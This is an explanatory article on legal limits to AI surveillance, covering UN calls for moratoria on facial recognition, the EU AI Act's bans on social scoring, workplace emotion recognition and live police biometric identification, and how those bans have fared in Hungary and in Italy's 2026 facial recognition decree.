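# Legal limits on AI surveillance: the EU AI Act's bans, export controls and human rights norms

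## What is AI surveillance, and what has the UN asked governments to do about it?

AI surveillance is the use of software to identify, track, rate or interpret people from data about them, on a scale that human watchers could not manage. For example, a police force with a thousand street cameras once needed officers to watch the footage, but software can now compare every face in it with a list of wanted people. Governments and international bodies have been trying to set limits since about 2019, and much of the debate is about remote biometric identification, social scoring and emotion recognition.

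### The techniques

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), software turns a face, iris, voice or way of walking into a digital representation, compares it with those on file, and estimates how likely it is that two of them belong to the same person. The system's operator decides how high that probability must be to count as a match. Identification is real-time if the system matches people as they pass the camera, or with no significant delay, and retrospective if investigators search recorded footage later.

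The same software can also confirm a person's identity, which takes far fewer comparisons. At an airport gate, a traveller presents a passport and the machine compares one face with one stored photograph. The traveller claims to be the passport holder, knows about the check and takes part in it. When police scan a crowd, the machine has to compare every passer-by with every entry in the database, although none of them has claimed an identity. Almost all of these passers-by are of no interest to the police.

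Social scoring is rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, where the rating leads to unfavourable treatment. A city would be doing this if it deducted points for late rent and jaywalking, then refused housing to residents with low totals. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud was similar, but it was not social scoring because it looked for fraud rather than grading citizens in general. It let authorities pool data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance, and according to OHCHR it targeted low-income and minority neighbourhoods. A Dutch court banned the system because it infringed the right to privacy.

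Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as face, voice or gait. OHCHR concluded that reading emotions automatically from faces lacks a solid scientific basis, because researchers have found only a weak association between expressions and emotions, and expressions vary with culture and context. An officer who stops a traveller because software labelled her face hostile is close to guessing.

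### What a small error rate does in a crowd

In this invented example, 100,000 people pass a camera in a day, and 20 of them are on a police watchlist. The system recognises 18 of the 20. Its false-match rate is 0.1%, which here means that it wrongly flags one in every thousand people who are not on the list. It therefore produces about 100 false alerts from the 99,980 people not on the list, in addition to the 18 correct ones. Only about 15% of the roughly 118 alerts are correct.

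An officer who acts on an alert will usually stop the wrong person, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent passer-by in a thousand. This happens because wanted people are rare, and everyone else in this crowd outnumbers them by about 5,000 to one. Cutting the false-match rate tenfold would still leave 10 false alerts to 18 true ones, and if the police did this by requiring a closer match, they would probably miss more of the people they want. The mistakes may also fall unevenly, as OHCHR warned of disproportionate effects on members of certain groups.

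Even a perfect system that found all 20 and flagged nobody else would scan 99,980 people whom no one suspected of anything, and the same equipment could list everyone who attended a rally. OHCHR argued that remote recognition undermines people's ability to go about their lives unobserved, with direct effects on free expression, assembly, association and movement. Greater accuracy does not remove this harm, and it gives protesters who fear reprisals more reason to worry because the system is more likely to identify them.

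### Who can bind whom

Governments have responded in three ways. One is to ban certain uses at home, as the EU does in its AI Act. Such a ban binds authorities and companies within the legislator's jurisdiction but not police forces outside it.

Another way to limit AI surveillance is to control supply. An exporting state can require its companies to get a licence before they sell to particular buyers, as the US does with its Entity List. Such a rule binds only the sellers, so a foreign agency can still buy cameras from another country or build its own.

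The third is to agree on norms that are not legally binding, such as UN resolutions or the voluntary Code of Conduct on export controls and human rights that a group of states issued in 2023. Their advantage is reach, because the UN General Assembly can address every government, including those that would never pass a ban.

When UN experts call for a halt to a technology, they are giving a non-binding opinion about what a binding treaty requires. The treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds the states that have joined it, and its Article 17 protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. OHCHR reads Article 17 as requiring any interference to have a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, and to be necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

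### The calls for moratoria

A moratorium, unlike a permanent ban, suspends sale or use only until stated safeguards exist. UN officials called for several moratoriums between 2019 and 2021, each with a different scope.

David Kaye was the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body on human rights. His 2019 report to the council, *Surveillance and human rights*, dealt mainly with spyware, meaning commercial programs such as NSO Group's Pegasus that break into a target's phone. It also considered facial recognition and emotion recognition, and cited reporting that China used facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance and record their movements.

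Kaye asked states to suspend the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of privately developed surveillance tools until they had a system of safeguards that complied with human rights. He said governments should grant export licences only if there was convincing evidence either that technical restrictions could confine the tools to lawful purposes or that the tools would go only to countries where an independent and impartial judicial body had to authorise their use. He also said companies should stop selling and supporting the tools until they could show adequate due diligence, transparency and accountability.

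Kaye proposed no permanent ban on any technology, though he argued that national law should, by default, prohibit the use of digital surveillance tools against journalists. His moratorium on private sales and exports would also have done little about surveillance technology that countries produce at home. Kaye noted in the UN Human Rights Council report that China appeared to produce much of its own, some of it in state-owned firms.

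In 2020 Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and head of OHCHR, reported on the policing of protests. She backed Kaye on export licences and recommended a permanent ban on using facial recognition to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly. She also recommended that states suspend all use of it in the context of peaceful assemblies, which would cover other uses too, such as searching the crowd for a suspect in a violent crime.

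The moratorium was to last at least until the authorities could show that they met privacy and data protection standards and that the technology had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. Bachelet also set five other conditions: human rights due diligence throughout the life of a system, independent oversight, strict data protection law, openness about suppliers and accuracy, and due diligence by any private company involved. Most of these concern institutions, so a better algorithm alone would not have ended the moratorium.

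In her 2021 report on privacy and AI, the OHCHR text that the definitions above draw on, Bachelet extended the call from protests to all public spaces. She recommended a moratorium on remote biometric recognition there, on the same terms and five conditions as in 2020. She did not limit this recommendation to real-time systems, although live facial recognition was her main example. She also proposed a general moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards are in place.

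Bachelet also wanted a ban on AI applications that cannot be used in compliance with human rights law. She named two: social scoring of individuals by governments, and systems that sort people into groups on grounds that discrimination law prohibits. She did not include emotion recognition, though she harshly criticized the science behind it and thought its use by public authorities risked undermining the rights to privacy, liberty and a fair trial.

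### How states responded

Governments hardly responded at first. Kaye presented his findings in June 2019, and *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium* (Freedex, 2019) quoted him as saying that surveillance tools were not "subject to any effective global or national control". The Council's session closed on 12 July with a resolution on new digital technologies, in which states commissioned a further study. They left out Kaye's report, as Computer Weekly reported in *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur’s call for halt to spyware sales* (2019). Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now blamed self-interest, saying that too many countries earned money from the trade or used the products. Licensing data partly supports his claim. Singapore and South Korea, two of the resolution's sponsors, were among at least 20 destinations for British interception equipment in 2018.

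Bachelet's 2021 report fared better, though only in diplomatic wording. On 7 October 2021, weeks after it appeared, the UN Human Rights Council noted her office's reports "with interest", which acknowledges them without endorsing them. The resolution, which Brazil and Germany led, also stated that AI and biometric recognition can result in racial discrimination, a point that the digital rights network APC welcomed. Her office followed with a 2022 report on spyware, encryption and the monitoring of public spaces, according to the Geneva Internet Platform.

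In October 2023 the UN Human Rights Council recognised that AI can pose serious risks to privacy when governments or companies use it to recognise faces, predict behaviour or score individuals. It also acknowledged that some new technologies may not be compatible with human rights law. Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression programme argued in an annotation on *Resolution 54/21 on the Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023) that later resolutions should ban emotion recognition.

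The fullest answer so far is resolution 79/175 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024). The Assembly cited Bachelet's 2021 report by its document number and borrowed some of its wording, but softened it on the way:

| | Bachelet, 2021 | General Assembly, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States should expressly ban it | States and others are "encouraged" to refrain from using it or to stop |
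| Other risky AI | Moratorium on sale and use if the risk is high | The same encouragement, covering use only, if the risks are "undue" |
| Remote biometric systems | Moratorium in public spaces | "Serious concerns" about proportionality if safeguards are lacking |

The resolution does not use the word "moratorium" or mention emotion recognition. Germany's mission to the UN, in its *Statement by Germany on the United Nations General Assembly Third Committee Resolution* (2024), singled out the new language on AI as a sign of collective commitment. One advantage of the milder wording was that no state formally opposed the text, and the UN General Assembly recorded its adoption as "without vote".

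That kind of consensus has since become harder to get. States had also adopted the UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023) without a vote. When that resolution was being revised in 2025, the topics under discussion included safeguards against the misuse of biometric and facial recognition, according to the Latin American group Derechos Digitales (2025). The conservative advocacy group C-Fam reported in *UN General Assembly expands global censorship* that what appears to be the revised text then passed in committee by 169 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. The United States, Argentina and Paraguay voted against it. The American objections that C-Fam relayed concerned free speech, sovereignty and a "centralized globalized model" of AI regulation, and did not mention facial recognition.

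In June 2026 Irene Khan, Kaye's successor as Special Rapporteur, warned the Human Rights Council about the rapid expansion of AI and digital surveillance, according to the advocacy group GICJ (2026). In November states adopted a Norwegian-led resolution on human rights defenders and new technology, which ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) called a landmark. Organisations that had lobbied for the resolution welcomed its attention to spyware, biometric surveillance and AI, but said in ISHR's *Civil society call for support for the resolution on human rights defenders* (2026) that its provisions create no new standards or obligations. The General Assembly had also put the privacy resolution back on the agenda for this session, whose human rights committee sat from 1 October to 20 November.

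### Does a call that binds nobody matter?

Any government can ignore all of this, and in 2019 governments did. Kaye seems to have expected that. He told a conference that July that he was not "sanguine" about how they would react, but hoped the call would at least focus attention on the issue.

Defenders reply that such texts supply standards that legislators can later write into law. States also behave as though the wording matters. When Germany and Brazil brought an earlier privacy resolution to the Assembly, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand spent weeks trying to narrow it, even though it would be non-binding, as SBS reported in *UN moves to strengthen digital privacy*.

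There is little evidence that binding laws cite the UN reports. The clear citations are in other non-binding texts, such as the 2024 resolution. In the EU's case, the only traceable borrowing is by the UN from the EU. The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Bachelet's report, published on 13 September, welcomed recent efforts to limit or ban real-time biometric recognition and cited the proposal among them. Her proposed ban on social scoring relied on an EU submission, a study for the Council of Europe and a draft UNESCO recommendation. Her 2020 report had also praised cities that already had bans or moratoria on facial recognition. Negotiations on the AI Act ran until 2024, so the 2021 report may still have influenced the final text, but this is unproven.

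## What does the EU AI Act ban, and what does it still allow?

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 5 bans the uses that lawmakers found unacceptable. High-risk systems stay legal as long as their providers and users meet specified duties, and most other software has few or no duties attached. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

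Article 5 originally contained eight bans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It did not change the surveillance bans.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main aid to interpreting the original eight bans. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators rely on them. *Prohibited practices*, an overview of the bans by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is based on them throughout. Each ban in Article 5 applies only if a case meets all of its conditions.

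### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It bans this only if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two tests.

One test for banned social scoring is whether the person is treated badly in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. A city that refuses someone housing because she jaywalks would meet this test. The other test is whether the treatment is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity, even if the context is the same. For example, a housing office that scores tenants on its own rent records, then bars one of them for ten years over a single late payment, might break the ban.

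The final text of the ban on social scoring is not limited to governments, although several online summaries describe it that way. The recital giving lawmakers' reasons for the ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, refers to scoring "by public or private actors". The Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur read it the same way. An insurer or a letting platform can therefore break the ban, as can a ministry. The Act goes further here than Bachelet, who named only scoring by governments.

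The ban also covers scoring systems narrower than those that grade citizens in general. One of the Bundesnetzagentur's examples is a welfare agency that uses AI to estimate how likely benefit claimants are to commit fraud, relying on unrelated data such as skin colour or ethnic origin. On that reading, a narrow fraud detector like the Dutch one could count as social scoring under the Act, depending on what data it used and what happened to the people it flagged.

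The Act still allows lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose. For example, a bank may score loan applicants on their finances, though this is a high-risk use.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers shared OHCHR's doubts about the science, but they limited the ban to two settings where an imbalance of power leaves people vulnerable. An employee who objects to the software may fear for her job, a risk that a customer does not take by hanging up on a call centre.

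The ban on emotion recognition at work covers virtual workplaces and every stage of employment, from recruitment to dismissal, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. In education, the ban extends to admission tests, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. An employer who uses AI to read emotions breaks the law even if the supplier's terms of use forbid that use.

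The Commission interprets the ban together with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, so the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, although its own wording does not mention such data. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives typing style, facial expressions, posture and voice as examples. Written text does not count, so Article 5 lets an employer run software that looks for anger in the words of employees' emails but forbids software that infers anger from how they type.

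The European Commission's guidelines treat pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so a system that detects a drowsy pilot falls outside the ban. The Commission is not quite consistent, because its questions and answers on the Act present the tired pilot as an example of the safety exception, but airlines may use the system under either reading.

According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines let a call centre track its employees' emotions if it does so only to train them and keeps the results from HR staff who could use them in assessments or promotions. A court might reject this allowance because Article 5 has exceptions for medical and safety reasons but none for training.

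### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5(1)(h), on real-time remote biometric identification, applies only if all of the following are true:

- Someone uses the system. The other surveillance bans also cover sale, but companies may sell live identification systems because police can lawfully use them under the exceptions, as Freshfields notes.
- The system carries out remote biometric identification.
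- It does so in real time.
- The place is publicly accessible.
- The purpose is law enforcement.
- The use is not strictly necessary for one of three listed objectives.

Some of these conditions are wider than they look under the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. A publicly accessible space can be privately owned and have conditions of entry, so a shopping mall counts. Law enforcement includes work that others do on behalf of the police.

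"Real time" includes short delays, so police can't evade the ban by waiting a minute before running a search. Freshfields explains that the delay generally becomes significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded her. Police who wait until the crowd has gone home to search the footage would therefore usually be outside the ban.

The three objectives that can justify live identification are:

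- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

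The Commission counts 16 very serious crimes in the annex, which does not include ordinary theft. Lawmakers started from the 32 offences in the EU's arrest warrant rules and reasoned that live identification would be far more necessary for some than for others. The exception for threats is looser because, according to the recitals, serious disruption of critical infrastructure could also put lives in imminent danger.

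### What police must do to use an exception

Police can use the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing live identification. Under Article 5(5), each state decides whether to pass such a law and which of the objectives and crimes it covers. A state that passes one must notify the Commission within 30 days, and it may set stricter rules than the Act does.

If a state has such a law and its police want to find a kidnapped child at a railway station, they must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They then need permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority must weigh the harm that could result from not using the system against the consequences for everyone it affects. They may give permission only if objective evidence or clear indications show that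 the search is necessary and proportionate. The search must also stay within strict limits of time, place and people.

In an urgent case, the police may start at once if they request permission within 24 hours, and they can register the system afterwards. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

Article 5(2) allows police to use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are targeting. If each of the 20 names on the watchlist in the earlier example contributed equally to the errors, limiting the search to one person would cut the number of passers-by wrongly flagged from 100 to about five. Most alerts would still be wrong, but police would approach far fewer innocent people. The authorities also may not take any decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone.

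Police must report each use of live identification to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. These authorities report yearly to the Commission, which publishes its own reports based on aggregated data. Because police register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, the public will learn about live identification mainly from the Commission's reports.

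### Three related bans

Article 5 also bans AI tools that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, even if people posted the photographs publicly themselves. It bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. AI also may not be used to predict solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to predict where crime will happen, or to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

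### Five cases

Small changes in who runs a system, or when, can move it from one category to another:

| Case | Under Article 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police match live faces in a square to find pickpockets | Banned | Every condition is present, and ordinary theft is not in Annex II |
| Police search the same footage the next day | Allowed, high-risk | The people have left, so the search is retrospective |
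| A shop runs the same live system to spot known shoplifters | Allowed, high-risk | The shop is acting for itself, not for the police |
| A call centre infers its employees' emotions from their voices | Banned | It is a workplace, the data is biometric, and there is no medical or safety reason |
| The call centre infers its customers' emotions from their voices | Allowed, high-risk | The customers are not at work or in education |

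"Allowed" here means only that Article 5 does not ban the system. The shop must still comply with Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but a shop can hardly get it from everyone who walks past the camera. Unless another exception covers the system, it is illegal under the GDPR.

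The call centre's software picks up both sides of each call, so the company must make sure that a tool bought to detect customers' emotions does not also detect those of its employees.

### What the bans leave out

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a private firm that an intelligence agency hires to run live facial recognition and gather intelligence is therefore outside the Act for that work. Police who use the same equipment to fight crime or protect public security must still comply, as must a company that sells one system for both national security and law enforcement.

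Terrorism can be a matter of either law enforcement or national security. Under the AI Act, police who want to find a terrorist suspect in a crowd need a national law and a judge's permission, but an intelligence service looking for the same person needs neither. The Court of Justice has held that states define their own essential security interests but cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. It is uncertain how far states could still relabel police work as national security.

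Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from some EU justice rules, so they may decide not to apply the ban on live identification. Europol and the border agency Frontex have no such exemption.

Retrospective identification is probably the larger omission. It can reveal who attended a demonstration, as a live search can, and police can run it over months of recordings. Lawmakers treated live use as more intrusive because its effects are immediate and leave little chance to check or correct a match. That is a reasonable ground for extra safeguards on live searches, but those safeguards do little for protesters who fear being identified later from recordings.

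Emotion recognition also remains legal outside work and education. Shops can use it on customers, and Article 5(1)(f) does not stop police or border guards from using it on people they question. However, OHCHR's criticism of the science applies at least as strongly to these police and border uses.

### High-risk duties postponed to December 2027

Lawmakers meant to regulate much of this through the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometric identification and emotion recognition. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were both late.

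The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and the obligations of providers and users. One of the postponed obligations is the main safeguard on retrospective identification. Under the Act as adopted (European Union, 2024), police who use a retrospective identification system in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or without undue delay, but the Act does not require this until December 2027.

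If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The same rule covers further units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore buy a retrospective search tool in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the duties apply. A private call centre might never have to meet them if its system stays unchanged.

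Article 50 already requires most organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, and the amendment did not postpone that duty. The fundamental rights assessment for live identification should also still apply, because Article 5 requires it, although the article that describes such assessments is among those delayed.

Data protection law still applies in full. Police must follow the Law Enforcement Directive, which permits biometric identification only where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. Companies and most other public bodies come under the GDPR. Its special rule on biometric data applies to data used to identify someone, so it offers less protection against emotion recognition. A system that reads a customer's mood without identifying her may need only an ordinary legal basis, such as the company's legitimate interests.

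### The dispute over the exceptions

In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance. That December, after a three-day negotiation, it accepted a ban with exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Critics argue that the exceptions create a legal basis for live recognition.

This argument is wrong if taken literally, because the legal basis has to come from national law and the AI Act doesn't oblige any state to pass one. It is stronger as a prediction about politics. A government that wants live recognition can now copy the objectives and safeguards from EU law and present its bill as a model of restraint. Its police will also need cameras and software in place before they can search for a missing child, and once they have them, each further search needs few extra resources. *Prohibited AI Practices under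 the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study that distinguishes absolute prohibitions from relative ones, also describes the article's restrictive scope as limited.

Lawmakers defended the exceptions in the recitals by arguing that in a few situations the public interest outweighs the risks. When someone has abducted a child, officers cannot watch every camera in a city, and a search the next day may come too late. Governments can also point out that the list of objectives is closed. Police who already have the cameras still may not use them on pickpockets, and only the EU, not a national parliament, can change that. The EU showed in 2026 that it is willing to reopen Article 5, though on that occasion it did so to add bans.

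The two sides disagree partly about what the harm is. If it comes from what police do with a match, requiring a judge's approval, a named target and a deletion rule can greatly limit it. But OHCHR's argument about going unobserved implies that scanning everyone who passes is itself harmful, and a warrant cannot prevent that, because police searching for one child still scan everyone in the station. Lawmakers recognised this harm when they wrote that live identification may evoke "a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling, but they accepted it for limited times and places.

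The safeguards are also weaker for now than lawmakers planned. Live identification under an exception is a high-risk use, so the Act's requirements on accuracy and data quality will not apply to it until December 2027 either. A state may therefore authorise it before those requirements take effect, whereas the moratorium Bachelet called for would have required proof of accuracy first.

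## Have the EU's bans held in practice?

There is little evidence so far because national authorities gained most of their enforcement powers only in August 2026, eighteen months after the bans began to apply. In the meantime, Hungary passed a law that tested the ban on live facial recognition, and Italy followed in September 2026.

### Who can punish a breach

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce Article 5, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for EU bodies such as Europol. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms it is the lower of the two amounts. In August 2026, the European Commission also gained its own powers over general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine under those powers is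 lower, at 3% of turnover or €15 million.

The AI Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a police force that illegally scans a crowd might receive only an order to stop and no fine.

If a national law conflicts with Article 5, the Commission can open infringement proceedings against the state, but it doesn't have to. It first sends a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the case to the EU's Court of Justice. This often takes years.

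### Why enforcement started later than the bans

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapters on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement of those already in force |
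| 2 December 2026 | The two bans on AI-generated sexual images |

Under the penalties and governance chapters, states had to set fines and appoint authorities. But the rules on how those authorities monitor the market and investigate are in another chapter. Except for an article on confidentiality, that chapter did not apply until August 2026. For a year, therefore, a state could have fines in law but no working system for imposing them.

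Many member states were still designating their authorities in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

The bans were binding law throughout this period. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that people affected by a banned practice could already ask a national court to stop it. Few people can do this in practice, because people rarely know when a camera has scanned their face in a crowd.

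There is no confirmed decision or fine under Article 5 as of early December 2026. Some websites list fines, but these listings are unreliable unless they lead back to an authority's own notice. A national authority may have issued a decision that attracted no attention. Even if none has, four months is little time to investigate and fine a company, so the lack of known fines is weak evidence that companies are complying.

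### The Commission's first review

The AI Act requires the Commission to check every year whether the list of bans needs changing. For its first review, published in May 2026, it consulted member states, invited public comments and searched a database of AI incidents. The Commission would consider a new ban only if a practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights and other EU law left a gap.

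Most member states at the meeting saw no need to change the list. They pointed out that enforcement had not begun and there was little practical experience. The Commission agreed and concluded that a fuller evaluation would have to wait.

The public consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed further bans. The European Commission reported that a significant number found the existing list sufficient, but that number included everyone who skipped the question. The consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, so many respondents may have had no view on the bans.

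The incidents came from an OECD monitor that uses AI to collect reports, mainly from the media. It listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission set aside almost half because the AI Act didn't apply to them or other EU law covered them, and selected about 30% of the total for closer study. Roughly two thirds of these, or some 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or seemed serious enough to compare with the banned practices. They included cases of real-time biometric identification and of emotion recognition at work.

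These numbers cannot show whether the bans reduced such practices. Only the last four of the 17 months came after the bans took effect, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. The summaries were often too short for officials to tell whether a case met the conditions of a ban. A database built on news reports will also miss surveillance that nobody has noticed. The review was better suited to finding gaps in the list of bans. It found one, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which lawmakers closed by adding two bans in 2026.

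Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration, where an officer might use it to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. The European Commission saw no immediate need for a ban because it had no empirical evidence that the duties on high-risk systems were insufficient to protect people's rights, but it marked the subject for further consideration.

That reasoning required evidence of how well the high-risk duties protect asylum seekers, which could not yet exist because the duties had not started to apply. Lawmakers have since postponed them to December 2027, so there can be none before then. The Commission could instead have relied on the reasons for the workplace ban, since an asylum seeker facing a border officer has even less power to object than an employee does.

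### Hungary and the Pride marches

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament changed the law on public assemblies. The change let police prohibit events that broke the country's 2021 "child protection" law, which restricts what minors can be shown about homosexuality. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. Anyone who attended a prohibited march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500, and police could use facial recognition to identify those who went. Parliament also extended facial recognition to all minor offences.

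Hungarian police can identify people without facial recognition cameras by sending a picture of an unknown person to the state's forensic institute, which compares it with a register of photographs from official documents. If officers do this days after a march, the search is retrospective and Article 5 does not forbid it.

Critics, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued that the process could be quick enough to count as real-time. Under the Commission's guidelines, a match that reached officers while the marchers were still in the street would be real-time identification. It would also be illegal, because catching people at a prohibited march is not one of the three permitted objectives.

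A search under the Hungarian law could therefore be banned or permitted, depending on how fast the institute worked. The difference hardly matters to a marcher, who faces the same fine whether the police identify her within minutes or a week later.

Rights groups asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings. The Commission replied that it was examining the amendments, but it had not opened a case over them before the march on 28 June. Police had prohibited the march, yet organisers estimated that as many as 200,000 people came, far more than in earlier years. In July the police announced that they would not fine the participants.

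The outcome was a political defeat for the government, but it left the legal question open. Because no fines were based on facial recognition, no participant had a penalty to challenge, and no court had to decide whether the matching was real-time. Police still used the law to prohibit a Pride march in Pécs that autumn, and in January 2026 prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor for helping to organise the June march.

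### Italy's decree

Italy's government, unlike Hungary's, presented its legislation as a way of carrying out the AI Act. On 24 June 2026 it sent parliament a draft decree, the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), to bring national law into line with the Act. Article 8 of the draft allowed police to use live identification in public places, and Article 10 allowed them to use facial recognition on recordings.

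Article 10 was the main problem. It let the authorities collect biometric data from everyone who entered certain places or events, such as stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case someone committed a crime. A public security officer chosen by the local police chief would be responsible for any search, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* explains, and no prosecutor or judge would have to approve it.

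The government tried to speed the decree through on 29 July, and opposition parties accused it of building a police state. The next day a Commission spokesperson repeated that the AI Act prohibits live identification in public, with narrow exceptions, and called this "a clear prohibition" (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*). The spokesperson added that the Commission did not have all the facts and could not judge the Italian case in advance, so the remark was much less than the rebuke, or even veto, that Italian newspapers took it for.

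The spokesperson was also talking about live identification, but the most disputed article dealt with recordings. The Italian government argued that collecting data and recognising people were separate stages, and that recognition would happen only after a crime. Italy's data protection authority wanted the decree to say so explicitly. It also thought the decree defined the places covered too broadly, and warned of mass surveillance. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data "contrary to the spirit of European legislation".

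### What changed on 4 August

Ministers approved a revised text on 4 August. According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the authorities may still keep images from squares, stadiums and marches for seven days, but may not process them biometrically in advance. The government also gave prosecutors a say over searches of recordings. The decree appeared in the official gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 and took effect on 30 September, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported.

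Italian press accounts of the drafts and the approved text describe these arrangements:

| Use | Who authorises it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Live, to prevent a serious threat or find a missing person or victim | Public prosecutor | 15 days, with a possible extension of 15 more, for a defined area and named people |
| Live, to find a suspect in criminal proceedings | Judge for preliminary investigations | Only for certain crimes that EU law lists |
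| On recordings | Public prosecutor, whom police must ask within 24 hours of starting | Only after a crime, and only for people already under suspicion |

The change to Article 10 is an improvement. If the cameras convert faces into biometric data only after a crime has happened, the software will never process the faces of most people who attend a match.

But in some places the authorities may link each face to the identity details on the person's ticket, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the published decree. Suppose 40,000 people enter a stadium with tickets in their own names, and one of them throws a flare. Police can take his face from the video and compare it with the pictures from the turnstiles, which already have names attached. The government can truthfully call him "already under suspicion", because police saw him throw the flare, but to find his name they have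 had to keep pictures of the other 39,999 people too.

Article 5 probably permits this if the police wait long enough before they search, because it has no general rule against storing images of a crowd. Data protection law is a more promising basis for a challenge, since it requires police to collect no more data than they need.

### Is a prosecutor independent enough?

Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from the government, which supports the view that they may authorise live searches under Article 5. But a prosecutor also represents one side in a criminal case. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) points out that Italian criminal procedure elsewhere leaves this kind of permission to a judge.

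In a 2021 Estonian case about telephone records, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs the investigation and may later bring the charges is not independent enough to authorise access to such data. Italy responded by transferring that decision to judges. The Court has not yet applied this reasoning to the AI Act, but a live scan of everyone in a square seems to require authorisation at least as independent as access to phone records does. The government's best answer is that preventive searches take place before any prosecution, so the prosecutor is not yet a party to a case.

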